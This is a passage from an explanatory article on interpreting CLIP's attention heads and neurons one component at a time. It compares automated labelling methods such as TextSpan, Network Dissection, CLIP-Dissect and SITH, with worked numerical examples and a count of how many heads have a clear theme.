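# Explaining neural network components one at a time: unclear attention heads and automated text labels

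## What it means to explain one component

Training adjusts the many numerical parameters that a neural network uses to compute its outputs, and nobody decides in advance what the network's individual parts will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those parts do after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can divide a network into components and look for the role of each, or they can start from a concept and look for components that match it. Automated labelling takes the first approach. A component here is a part defined by the network's architecture, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. A labelling method examines the component, usually while the network processes images or texts, and assigns it a short text description, called a label.

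In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) labelled attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some of the labels were easy to read, while others were lists of phrases with nothing evident in common. What we can conclude about a head from either kind of label depends on how such a network passes information from one part to the next.

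### The residual stream and attention heads

The version of CLIP's image encoder that Gandelsman and colleagues studied is a transformer, the architecture that current language models also use. A transformer divides its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that much later work follows, in which each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. A token's vector at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Layers communicate through it, but it does no processing of its own. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, where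 writing means adding a vector.

Layers come in two kinds. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately and consists of neurons, each of which produces one number per token. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several attention heads that run in parallel. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, and the weights sum to one. The head transforms the vectors of those tokens with its own matrix, averages them according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream through an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study where information comes from, which the weights determine, separately from which information moves, which the matrices determine.

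Labelling heads one at a time relies on each head adding its own vector to the residual stream. This is hard to see in the usual presentation of attention, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, so the layer looks like a single operation. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the two descriptions give the same result.

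### CLIP's image representation as a sum

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both output vectors of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones. This places images and texts in a shared space, where closer vectors indicate a better match. CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class and chooses the class whose sentence is closest to the image.

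Radford and colleagues made the last step from each encoder into the shared space a plain linear projection, where some earlier methods had used a non-linear one. They noticed no difference in training efficiency. For interpretability the choice matters a good deal, because a linear projection of a sum equals the sum of the projections. The image encoder takes its output from one extra token, the class token, whose final vector is itself a running sum. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore write the whole image representation as

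$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P z^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c^{\,l,h}(I) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^{\,l}(I)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $P$ the projection matrix and $z^0$ the starting vector of the class token. After projection, $c^{\,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the class token, and $m^{\,l}$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds. Each head's term splits further into one piece per image token, since the head's output is a weighted sum over tokens.

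Every term in this sum is a vector in the space shared by images and text, which has 768 dimensions in the model ViT-L. The dot products of a text vector with the individual terms add up to its dot product with the full image representation, so we can calculate how much each head contributes to an image's match with "a photo of a dog". Gandelsman and colleagues illustrate this with a head that specialises in places. For one photograph, the head's strongest match among the descriptions they had chosen for the head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to that match.

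However, CLIP's training only required the total, not any single head's term, to resemble the vector of a sentence. Whether words can describe the direction of a given head's term is therefore an empirical question. Layer normalization, a nonlinear rescaling that many versions of CLIP apply just before the projection, is a smaller complication. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation it uses for each image, fold the scale into $P$, and divide the leftover constant equally among the attention terms. The sum remains exact for that image, but the scale of each head's term now depends on what all the other components added.

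The formula is simple for a plain vision transformer but does not carry over directly to variants that restrict attention to windows or blocks of the image. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) aims to overcome this limit. Some versions of CLIP use a convolutional network, with attention only in a final pooling layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes their output as a similar sum, and observes that each head in this layer encodes several concepts because CLIP learns many more concepts than the layer has heads.

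### Direct effects, indirect effects and mean-ablation

Each term in the sum is a component's direct effect, which is what it adds straight to the final representation. Its indirect effect is its influence on the output through later components. Because all components write to one shared stream, the output of any component can affect any component downstream, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes for language models. The sum includes indirect effects in the terms of those later components. If an early MLP responded to fur and a late head relied on that signal to add a vector for "dog", that vector would appear only in the head's term.

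For this reason, the sum is better for describing a finished computation than for predicting how a change will affect the output. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University site, gives a simple example. Adding a vector to the stream at some layer changes the contributions of all later layers in non-linear ways, so one cannot calculate the new output by adding the vector to the old total. The note acknowledges that additive interventions often work in practice, but argues that experiments have to establish this because the architecture does not guarantee it.

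Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to measure how much a direct effect matters. They replaced a component's term in the sum with its average over the images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and recorded how far zero-shot accuracy fell. The average keeps what the component adds to every image and removes what varies between images. When they did this to all MLP layers of ViT-L-14 at once, accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12%. It fell from 70.22% to 67.04% in a smaller model and from 77.95% to 76.30% in a larger one. Mean-ablating the attention layers before the last four also changed accuracy little, but including those four reduced it drastically. They therefore set aside the MLPs and early attention layers and labelled only the heads in the last four attention layers, 64 in total for ViT-L.

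This result doesn't show that the MLPs do nothing, because the ablation changed only their terms in the final sum, and every later layer still received the original MLP outputs. In a follow-up a year later, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured what each neuron contributes through later attention heads, which they call the second-order effect. Removing this contribution for all neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages and recomputing the later layers reduced it only to 52.3%. (They call this second measure the indirect effect. It also includes the neurons' direct effect on the output, but that is negligible for MLP neurons in CLIP.) They attribute the smaller drop from this broader intervention to self-repair, in which later components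 partly compensate for a missing one, so that the drop in accuracy understates what the component was doing.

### A clear head and an unclear one

To label the 64 heads, Gandelsman and colleagues used TextSpan, an algorithm that picks from a fixed list the descriptions that account for most of the variation in a head's output. The top five descriptions for head 8 of layer 22 (L22.H8) were of photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X, so "letters" is an obvious label. Other heads had descriptions that were about as consistent, such as five shapes or five textures.

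L21.H4, one layer earlier, is harder to interpret. Its top five descriptions are "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R", "Dramatic skies" and "Ancient castle walls". With effort, a reader could connect the last two, and perhaps the bridge, as parts of a landscape photograph, but the dogs and the letter R are hard to fit in. Other heads fall in between, such as L23.H11, whose list starts with the letters N and J and continues with "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". Deciding which heads are clear takes judgement, and where the study needed a role for each head, the researchers assigned the roles by hand from the lists.

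The study offers three possible explanations for the unclear heads. Some heads may not correspond to any coherent property. The candidate set does not cover every image property, so a head may have a role that no candidate describes. And some heads may work together, with a coherent role that appears only when their outputs are considered together. The study did not test these explanations against one another.

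Different heads may be unclear for different reasons. L21.H4 might lack a coherent property, while the list of candidate descriptions might be missing the right one for another head. Both reasons can also apply to the same head. A head with no coherent property of its own may belong to a group that has one, and the list may not include a description of what the group does. The top-ranked descriptions alone can't settle such cases. For example, "An image with dogs" is among the top five for at least four heads in layers 21 and 22. This could be because the heads share a task or because the image set contains many dogs.

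The restriction to direct effects also matters for the idea of collaboration, because a head in layer 21 can influence two later attention layers as well as the MLPs. If the head is mainly used to supply them with information, its own term in the sum may reveal little about that use, and TextSpan would label a by-product of the head's main function.

### What "this head does X" can mean

Here, a component's "role" is a single property or operation that accounts for most of what the component does. But "what the component does" is ambiguous. For example, "L22.H8 is the letters head" can mean three separate things: that the head responds to letters in the image, that it writes letter-related vectors into the representation, and that the network needs it to recognise letters.

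What a component responds to can differ from what it writes to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature (a neuron or a direction in the model's internal space) that becomes active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it moved the model's output toward the concept of war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Across four models, descriptions based on what activates a feature generally predicted its activation better, while descriptions based on its effect on the output better matched the text that the model produced under amplification. For an attention head, even "responds to" is ambiguous, because a head has no single activation level to observe. It could refer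 to the tokens that receive most of the head's attention weight or to the images that produce a large output from it, and these may differ.

Whether the network needs the component is a separate question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses. They note that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, finding letters in the output of L22.H8 would not show whether anything depends on them. An intervention such as ablation addresses this, but Hu and colleagues warn that it shows that a component matters causally and may not show what the component does, because several accounts of its role can predict the same drop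 in performance. They give the example of zebra finches, in which silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but the bird recovers from the deficit caused by a permanent lesion there. They interpret this as evidence that sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits and does not isolate what the region itself contributes.

TextSpan's labels describe what a head writes, and only its direct effect on the final representation. The mixed list for L21.H4 is therefore evidence about the vectors that this head adds to that representation. The images that produce its largest outputs might still have something in common, and later heads might still depend on it for one specific thing. Gandelsman and colleagues did partly check what several heads respond to. For each one, they retrieved the images for which the head's output was closest to its top description, and the images matched the text.

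## How automated methods choose a text label for a component

TextSpan produced the list of letters for L22.H8 and the mixed list for L21.H4 by the same calculation over the same candidate sentences. How much a reader can infer from either list depends on how that calculation works. Other labelling methods score candidates by different rules, so their labels should be interpreted differently.

### TextSpan step by step

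Gandelsman and colleagues ran CLIP on a set of images and recorded the vector that one head adds to the representation of each image. They also used CLIP's text encoder to turn a list of candidate descriptions into vectors. The dot product of a description's vector with the head's output for an image measures how well the description matches what the head added to that image's representation.

Before the search begins, TextSpan projects each candidate onto the span of the head outputs, which is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding those outputs. This discards the part of a description that the head has no way to express. The search then runs in rounds:

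1. Take the dot product of every candidate with every head output.
2. For each candidate, compute the variance of its dot products over the images. Add the candidate with the highest variance to the list.
3. Subtract from every head output its component along the winning candidate, and do the same to every other candidate.
4. Repeat until the list has the desired length.

If $c_k$ is the head's output on image $k$ and $r_j$ is the vector of candidate $j$, each round picks

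$$j^* = \arg\max_j \operatorname{Var}_k \langle r_j, c_k \rangle$$

and then replaces every output $c_k$ with

$$c_k - \frac{\langle c_k, r_{j^*}\rangle}{\lVert r_{j^*}\rVert^2}\, r_{j^*}$$

TextSpan uses the variance because a head may add nearly the same vector to every image's representation. That constant vector could give a description a high average score even though it doesn't help distinguish one image from another. It doesn't affect the variance, and mean-ablation similarly leaves it in place.

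A small example shows how the rounds work. Suppose a head has two-dimensional outputs and we have recorded them on four images. The candidates are "red", "dog" and "sunset", with the vectors shown below.

| Candidate | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| dog (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| sunset (0.8, 0.6) | 3 | 1.8 | −1.8 | −3 | 6.12 |

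TextSpan picks "red" first, then removes the horizontal direction from the outputs and the labels. The outputs become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). "Dog" is still (0, 1), but "sunset" shrinks to (0, 0.6). "Dog" now has a variance of 1 and "sunset" has 0.36, so TextSpan picks "dog" second, and the final list is "red, dog".

Sunset came second in the first round but lost to dog in the second, because most of its score came from what it shares with red. TextSpan does not rescale the shortened candidates to their original length. If it did, sunset would become identical to dog and they would tie. Descriptions that resemble an earlier winner are therefore at a disadvantage, which makes a list with a clear theme more impressive. After picking the letter V for L22.H8, TextSpan picked F, D, T and X, even though each had lost whatever it shared with the letters picked before it.

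Mixed lists are harder to interpret. In the example, red accounts for 9 of the outputs' total variance of 10 and dog for 1, but someone who saw only the words "red, dog" might conclude that the head has no theme. Gandelsman and colleagues published their lists without these shares, so the list for L21.H4 would look the same whether the head had one dominant description and four minor ones or five of similar weight.

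Other lists might also have done equally well. TextSpan tries to find the set $\mathcal{T}$ of descriptions that explains the most variance,

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \operatorname{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - \bar{c}) \rVert^2$$

where $K$ is the number of images, $\bar{c}$ is the average output and $\operatorname{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span of the chosen descriptions. This problem has no closed-form solution, so TextSpan builds the set greedily, one description at a time. In the example, red and dog together explain all of the variance. But so do red and sunset, and so do dog and sunset, because any two of these candidates span the plane. All three pairs do equally well on the objective, and only the greedy order decides between them.

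A label also covers both ends of a direction. Two of the four outputs point towards red and two point away from it, and both pairs count towards the variance in the same way. The label "red" therefore means that the head's outputs vary along this axis, not that the head adds red to every image.

Gandelsman and colleagues got their candidate labels by asking ChatGPT for short, generic characteristics that could apply to many kinds of images. They looked at the first results and then asked for more examples of patterns they had found there, such as colours and letters, which brought the list to 3,498 sentences. The letter theme of L22.H8 was therefore easy to see partly because the researchers had already added more descriptions of letters to the list.

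TextSpan ran for up to 60 rounds per head. Replacing each head's term with its projection onto its 60 descriptions, and mean-ablating everything else, lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 72.77%. This is good evidence that the full set of descriptions covers what the heads contribute. It is weaker evidence for any particular label, because each head in ViT-L has an inner dimension of 64. Its outputs vary in only about 64 directions, so 60 independent descriptions of almost any kind would cover most of them.

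### Overlap with annotated regions

TextSpan depends on head outputs and sentences sharing a space in CLIP. Most networks have no such shared space, so earlier methods compared when a component is active with when a concept is present.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each unit in such a network produces an activation map, a grid with one number per location. The researchers set a threshold for each unit so that it exceeds the threshold at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the regions above the threshold as the unit's mask. Then they compared this mask with regions where human annotators had marked a concept, using the intersection over union (IoU):

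$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region annotated with concept $c$. The score is 1 if the mask and the region always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The label is the concept with the highest score, if that score exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the unit does not count as a detector of any concept.

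The candidates are the labels in Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of annotated images. It has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. An algorithm assigned the colour labels, and the rest came from the existing collections. The researchers merged synonyms, removed 29 words they considered too general (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten images.

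The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit's mask and a concept's region have the same total area, an overlap of just under 8% of that area is enough to pass. For concepts that fill large parts of images, however, even a unit that activates only inside the concept can score low. If a concept covers 10% of all locations and a unit exceeds its activation threshold at 0.5% of locations, all inside the concept, the IoU is only 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold altered the number of detectors in each network but left the ranking of the networks stable. This stability supports using the score to compare networks, which was their main purpose, more than it supports the label of any single unit near the threshold.

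They also point out that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score poorly, however clear the concept is to a person. Adding a concept takes a lot of work because someone has to mark it pixel by pixel.

### Logical combinations of concepts

One can get more out of the same annotations by combining them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU score but let the label be a logical formula, built from concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One of their neurons has the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". If $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{C})$ is the set of all formulas over the concepts $\mathcal{C}$, the label is

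$$\arg\max_{L \in \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{C})} \mathrm{IoU}(n, L)$$

for neuron $n$. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. At each step the procedure keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends each of them by one more concept in every possible way, and keeps the ten best of the results.

For an image classifier, the method again took its basic concepts from Broden's annotations, using only the 1,105 concepts in one of Broden's source datasets. When limited to one concept, it labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula joined bullrings with pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excluded football fields and railings. The unit looks like a detector of sports grounds, so "bullring" was a poor label. The average IoU across all neurons in the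 layer rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

Some of this rise would happen with any neuron, because a longer formula can fit more patterns. A person has to judge from the formula whether the extra terms reveal a concept or only improve the fit.

The method also works on text, with different candidate concepts. Mu and Andreas examined a language model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The candidates were part-of-speech tags and the 2,000 most common words in the data, each with a separate version for each sentence, plus four concepts for how much the two sentences' words overlap. They also added an operator that stands for a word and its five nearest neighbours in meaning. One neuron had a five-concept formula whose core was that "man" appears in the first sentence and not in the second. With these candidates,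 the method can find only rules about which words occur, and the model may well use other kinds of rules.

Beam search can drop a formula early that would have led to the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a search that always finds the formula with the highest score. In its simplest setting, this search took 0.08 seconds per unit on average, compared with 2.77 seconds for ordinary beam search. The paper also reports that beam search has more trouble finding the best formula when explaining a broader range of a neuron's activations instead of only the strongest. Some imprecise labels may therefore come from the search, even when the right concepts were available.

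### Letting CLIP do the annotating

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead of human annotations to estimate which concepts are present in each probe image. CLIP is used only to label the neurons, which can come from any vision network. For each probe image $x_i$ and candidate text $t_m$, the method computes $P_{i,m}$, the dot product of their CLIP embeddings. It also records the neuron's activation on each image, averaged over locations. It then chooses the candidate text whose CLIP scores across the probe images are most similar to the neuron's activations.

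The obvious measure of similarity is the cosine,

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \frac{P_{:,m}^{\top} q_k}{\lVert P_{:,m}\rVert \, \lVert q_k \rVert}$$

where $q_k$ holds the activations of neuron $k$. Oikarinen and Weng found that this performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. The rule they settled on, SoftWPMI, concentrates on the images that activate it most:

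$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + p(x_i \in B_k)\,(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

$B_k$ is the set of images that show the neuron's concept. Nobody knows exactly which images belong to it, so the rule gives each image a probability of belonging. The image that activates the neuron most gets 0.998, the hundredth gets 0.97, and images further down get 0. $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the candidate when it classifies the image. The sum is therefore high if CLIP assigns the candidate a high probability for nearly all of the top hundred images.

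The last term lowers the score of candidates that fit everything. To estimate $p(t_m)$, Oikarinen and Weng averaged how well the text describes the top images of all the neurons in the same layer, so a neuron's label depends partly on the other neurons in its layer. TextSpan has no such correction and treats every head separately, so it can give "An image with dogs" to several heads.

By default, the candidates are the 20,000 most common English words, and a user can replace them with any other list. The images and the candidates no longer have to match each other, with a surprising result. Oikarinen and Weng used as probe data a collection that contains no dogs, CIFAR-100, and the method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 output neurons that detect dog breeds. CLIP can apparently tell that an image of something else looks slightly more like one breed than another. But the same dependence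 on CLIP is a limitation. The method works poorly where CLIP does, for instance on astronomical images, and it ignores where in an image a neuron is active, which makes simple local patterns harder to identify. (A contemporary method, MILAN, avoids the candidate list by training a model to write captions for a neuron's top images.)

### Weighted sums of concepts

A logical formula treats each concept as present or absent, and the neuron as on or off. Linear explanations keep the degrees. They approximate the activation $f(x)$ of a neuron on input $x$ as

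$$f(x) \approx \sum_m w_m\, s_m(x)$$

where $s_m(x)$ measures how strongly concept $m$ appears in the input and all but a few of the weights $w_m$ are zero. The score is how closely the sum follows the actual activations. If a neuron responds strongly to dogs and weakly to wolves, a linear explanation can give "dog" a large weight and "wolf" a small one, where "dog OR wolf" would put them on the same footing. The candidates can be any concepts for which a presence score is available, whether from human annotators or from a model such as CLIP.

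The weights also show how much each word contributes, which TextSpan's lists leave out. For example, they distinguish "mostly red, with a little dog" from "half red, half dog". But a weighted sum with many small terms is hard to turn into a statement about what the neuron does.

### Labelling directions in a head's weights

All these methods need probe data, and their labels may reflect the data as much as the component. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which derives labels from the weights of CLIP's attention heads.

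SITH ignores a head's attention weights and looks only at its value-output matrix $W_{VO}$, which determines what information the head moves. It factorises this matrix with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece has a reading direction $u_i$, a writing direction $v_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. If the token that the head attends to has a component along $u_i$, the head adds a vector along $v_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. ViT-L has 64 pieces per head, or 4,096 across the heads in its last four layers. SITH labels each direction separately, so a head gets many labels, whereas TextSpan gives it one list.

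To label a writing direction, SITH passes $v_i$ through CLIP's final normalisation and projection into the space shared with text. Image and text vectors occupy somewhat different regions of this space, so SITH subtracts the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors. It computes the average image vector from a large set of captioned images, and this is the only step that relies on data. The candidate labels come from ConceptNet 5.5, a knowledge base with about 1.35 million concepts, many of them short phrases.

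The simplest final step is to list the $k$ concepts closest to the direction, called top-k selection. Gentile and colleagues object that this misses combined meanings. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the concept list contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest single concept captures half of the meaning. They instead fit the direction with a sum of a few concepts, using non-negative weights.

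Matching pursuit is the usual greedy method for such a fit. It picks the concept closest to the target vector, computes the best weights for the concepts chosen so far, and subtracts the weighted sum. What remains is the residual, and the next concept is the one that best matches the residual. This can give accurate sums of unrelated concepts, so Gentile and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to the concepts already on the list. They call the result Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, or COMP. According to the pseudocode in the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, it scores a candidate $\gamma_j$ as

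$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma_j) = \langle r, \gamma_j \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \langle \gamma_i, \gamma_j \rangle$$

where $r$ is the residual, $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen and $\lambda$ sets the importance of coherence. With $\lambda = 0$ this is plain matching pursuit.

A second small example shows the effect of $\lambda$. Let the direction to be labelled be $(12, 4, 3)/13$, and let the concepts be "red" $(1, 0, 0)$, "dog" $(0, 1, 0)$ and "crimson" $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. Red is closest, so it is chosen first, leaving the residual $(0, 4, 3)/13$. Dog matches the residual with a score of 0.31 and crimson with 0.14, so plain matching pursuit picks dog next. But crimson has a similarity of 0.8 to red, and $\lambda$ times that similarity is added to its score. At $\lambda = 0.2$ crimson's total is 0.30, still just below dog's 0.31. At $\lambda = 0.3$ its total is 0.38,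 and the label becomes "red, crimson".

A label's fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original vector and the weighted sum. It is 0.97 for "red, dog" and 0.95 for "red, crimson". The second label is easier to read but slightly less accurate, and it leaves out the larger part of the residual.

Top-k selection would also choose red and crimson here, because they are the two concepts closest to the direction, but it doesn't use the residual. If crimson were an exact synonym of red, top-k would still choose it, although it would add nothing to the fit. COMP at $\lambda = 0.3$ would give the synonym a score of 0.30 and choose dog instead.

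### Fidelity against coherence

Gentile and colleagues compared the three procedures on the last layer of ViT-L, with lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts. They measured fidelity by cosine similarity and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate the coherence of each list from 1 to 5. Top-k lists were highly coherent but reconstructed the directions poorly, and longer lists hardly helped because they mostly added similar concepts. Plain matching pursuit reconstructed the directions well, but its lists were often disjointed even with five concepts. COMP fell between the two, with sums close to the original vectors and mostly coherent lists. The three layers before the last gave the same ordering.

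These results show that COMP offers a good compromise if one wants both properties. They are less informative about whether the directions themselves are coherent. COMP selects concepts for their similarity to one another, so a coherent list is partly due to the scoring rule. For example, COMP labels the strongest writing direction in L23.H8 "pink red, red telephone, red and white factors, scarlet reds, red background". This label is weaker evidence of a theme than TextSpan's five letters, because TextSpan's rule penalises repetition.

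The coherence term does not always produce a single theme, though. One writing direction of L23.H0 got "comforting drink", "paramount titles", "steel wines" and "stainless iron", which Gentile and colleagues could summarise only as steel plus drink. Other directions in the same head got lists about leather or paper, which fit a head that deals with materials.

No procedure reconstructed every direction fully, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some directions also carry information that means nothing to people. When they replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions, zero-shot accuracy hardly fell on several datasets, so what the labels missed mattered little for those tasks. Of the four layers, the earlier ones had lower fidelity. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* suggests that earlier layers may deal with simpler visual features,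 for which ConceptNet has few entries. The final projection may also suit their directions less well, because it normally acts on the residual stream only after the last layer.

Labels read off the weights describe what a head can write but not how often it does so, which depends on the attention weights and on how far real inputs point along the reading direction. A second limit is that singular vectors have no fixed sign. Reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, but a sum of concepts with non-negative weights describes only the version it was given. For example, the strongest piece of L23.H4 reads a direction whose concepts concern women and writes one whose concepts concern men. An input that points the opposite way along the reading direction makes the head write the opposite of the "men" direction, and the label describes neither of these opposite directions.

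SITH and TextSpan agree on several heads. For L20.H4, TextSpan's list includes a pair of subjects, five subjects and a trio of friends. SITH labels the head's strongest writing direction "two girls, doublepack, two combatants, comedy duos, two credit cards". This agreement makes it less likely that the counting theme comes from the choice of images, since SITH uses hardly any. But both methods rely on CLIP's own text encoder and would share any errors that come from it.

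### Some candidate always wins

Every scoring rule in this section picks the highest-scoring candidate from a list. Even if a component responded to nothing in particular, one candidate would fit its outputs slightly better than the rest. TextSpan therefore returns a description for any head whose outputs vary at all, and CLIP-Dissect returns a word for any neuron.

The best match in a long list of candidates can score well above a typical candidate by chance. If the candidates and the vector to be labelled were all random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, a typical candidate would have a cosine similarity near zero to the vector, but the best of 3,498 would have about 0.13 and the best of 1.35 million about 0.18. Real sentences are not random directions, so these figures do not apply directly to TextSpan or SITH. But they illustrate why the best score needs a baseline, such as the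 score that the same procedure gives to a random vector.

A minimum score, such as the 0.04 in Network Dissection, filters out the weakest matches but does not guarantee that the rest have a clear meaning. Among the example neurons that Mu and Andreas show for their language model, the one with the highest IoU (0.586) is one they marked as unclear. The neuron's formula requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes a few words from the second. Most sentence pairs probably satisfy this formula, so any neuron that is active on most pairs will score well.

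A label therefore shows that one candidate scored higher than the others on a particular list under a particular scoring rule, but not whether the component has a role at all.

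## The view that many components have a role of their own

On the most optimistic reading of these labels, the attention head is a natural unit of explanation. Gandelsman and colleagues describe heads that each capture one property of an image, with different directions in a head's output representing different values of that property. A colour head, for example, would have one direction for red and another for grey. They conclude that a scalable understanding of transformers is attainable. Gentile and colleagues go further and call specialised heads a fundamental property of vision-language models, regardless of model size or training method. Both groups hold that such heads are common, that different methods find the same ones, and that they recur in separately trained models, though neither claims that every head has a role.

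Specialisation is plausible because a head has only one set of attention weights for each token, so everything it passes to the class token comes from the same mixture of patches. A head that handles only letters can concentrate its attention on the lettering in a picture, but if it also handled skies, it would have to divide its attention between the two.

### How many heads have a single theme

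The main table of the 2023 study lists nine heads with the names that Gandelsman and colleagues gave them: geo-locations, counting, letters, colours, animals, objects, textures, shapes and locations. The descriptions for the counting head, L23.H10, are "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" and three sentences about the numbers 3, 10 and 15. But the researchers selected these nine heads, so we can't tell from the table how common such heads are. Their appendix also gives the top five descriptions for the other heads, but they don't count how many of those heads are clear.

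A simple rule for this count is that a head passes if all five of its descriptions answer the same specific question, such as "which colour?", "which number?" or "where?". "What is in the picture?" is too general, because almost any noun would answer it. By this rule, 14 of the 48 heads in layers 20 to 22 pass. H3 and H10 in layer 23 also pass, so the total is at least 16 of the 64 heads in these four layers.

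| Property | Heads that pass |
|---|---|
| Place | L20.H6, L21.H1, L21.H11, L22.H2, L22.H12, L22.H13, L23.H3 |
| Colour | L21.H0, L21.H9, L22.H10, L22.H11 |
| Texture or pattern | L22.H0 |
| Shape | L22.H1 |
| Animal | L22.H6 |
| Letter | L22.H8 |
| Number | L23.H10 |

(The main table of the study calls the texture head L23.H12, but the appendix gives the same five descriptions to L22.H0. The count follows the appendix.)

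Another reader would classify a few heads differently. L22.H12 passes because its descriptions are all places (a desert, an ocean sunset, a rainforest, a countryside sunrise and a city at night), although one could argue that they are about light as much as place. L22.H3, which the researchers named "Objects", fails. Its descriptions are legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table, and the only question that fits all five is the general one. L22.H7 fails narrowly because four of its descriptions are the four seasons but the fifth is "Posed shot". At least four other heads in these three layers also have four of five descriptions that share a property, so a more lenient rule would pass at least 19 of the 48.

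It is therefore fair to say that many heads have a theme, but not that most do. There is one clear head in layer 20, four in layer 21 and nine in layer 22. This increase may not continue, since several heads in layer 23 have mixed lists.

Place and colour account for 11 of the 16 heads, so several heads often share a property. Some of the lists suggest that heads sharing a property specialise in different parts of it. The lists for L21.H9 and L22.H10 mostly contain bright colours such as purple, orange and pink, while those for L21.H0 and L22.H11 contain greys, sepia and black and white, each with one mention of red. The lists for L21.H1, L21.H11 and L22.H13 contain countries and regions, while those for L22.H2 and L23.H3 contain kinds of place, such as a subway station or an airport terminal. "Colour" and "place" may be too coarse as names for what these heads do, even where the theme is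 obvious.

### Finding images with a single head

A theme in a list of sentences could come from the sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues also compared images with each other through one head at a time, which needs no text at all. For a starting image $I$, they computed

$$\langle c^{\,l,h}(I),\, c^{\,l,h}(I') \rangle$$

for every other image $I'$ in the dataset and retrieved the images with the highest values. If a head responds to colour, the images it brings back should share colours with the first one and may differ in everything else.

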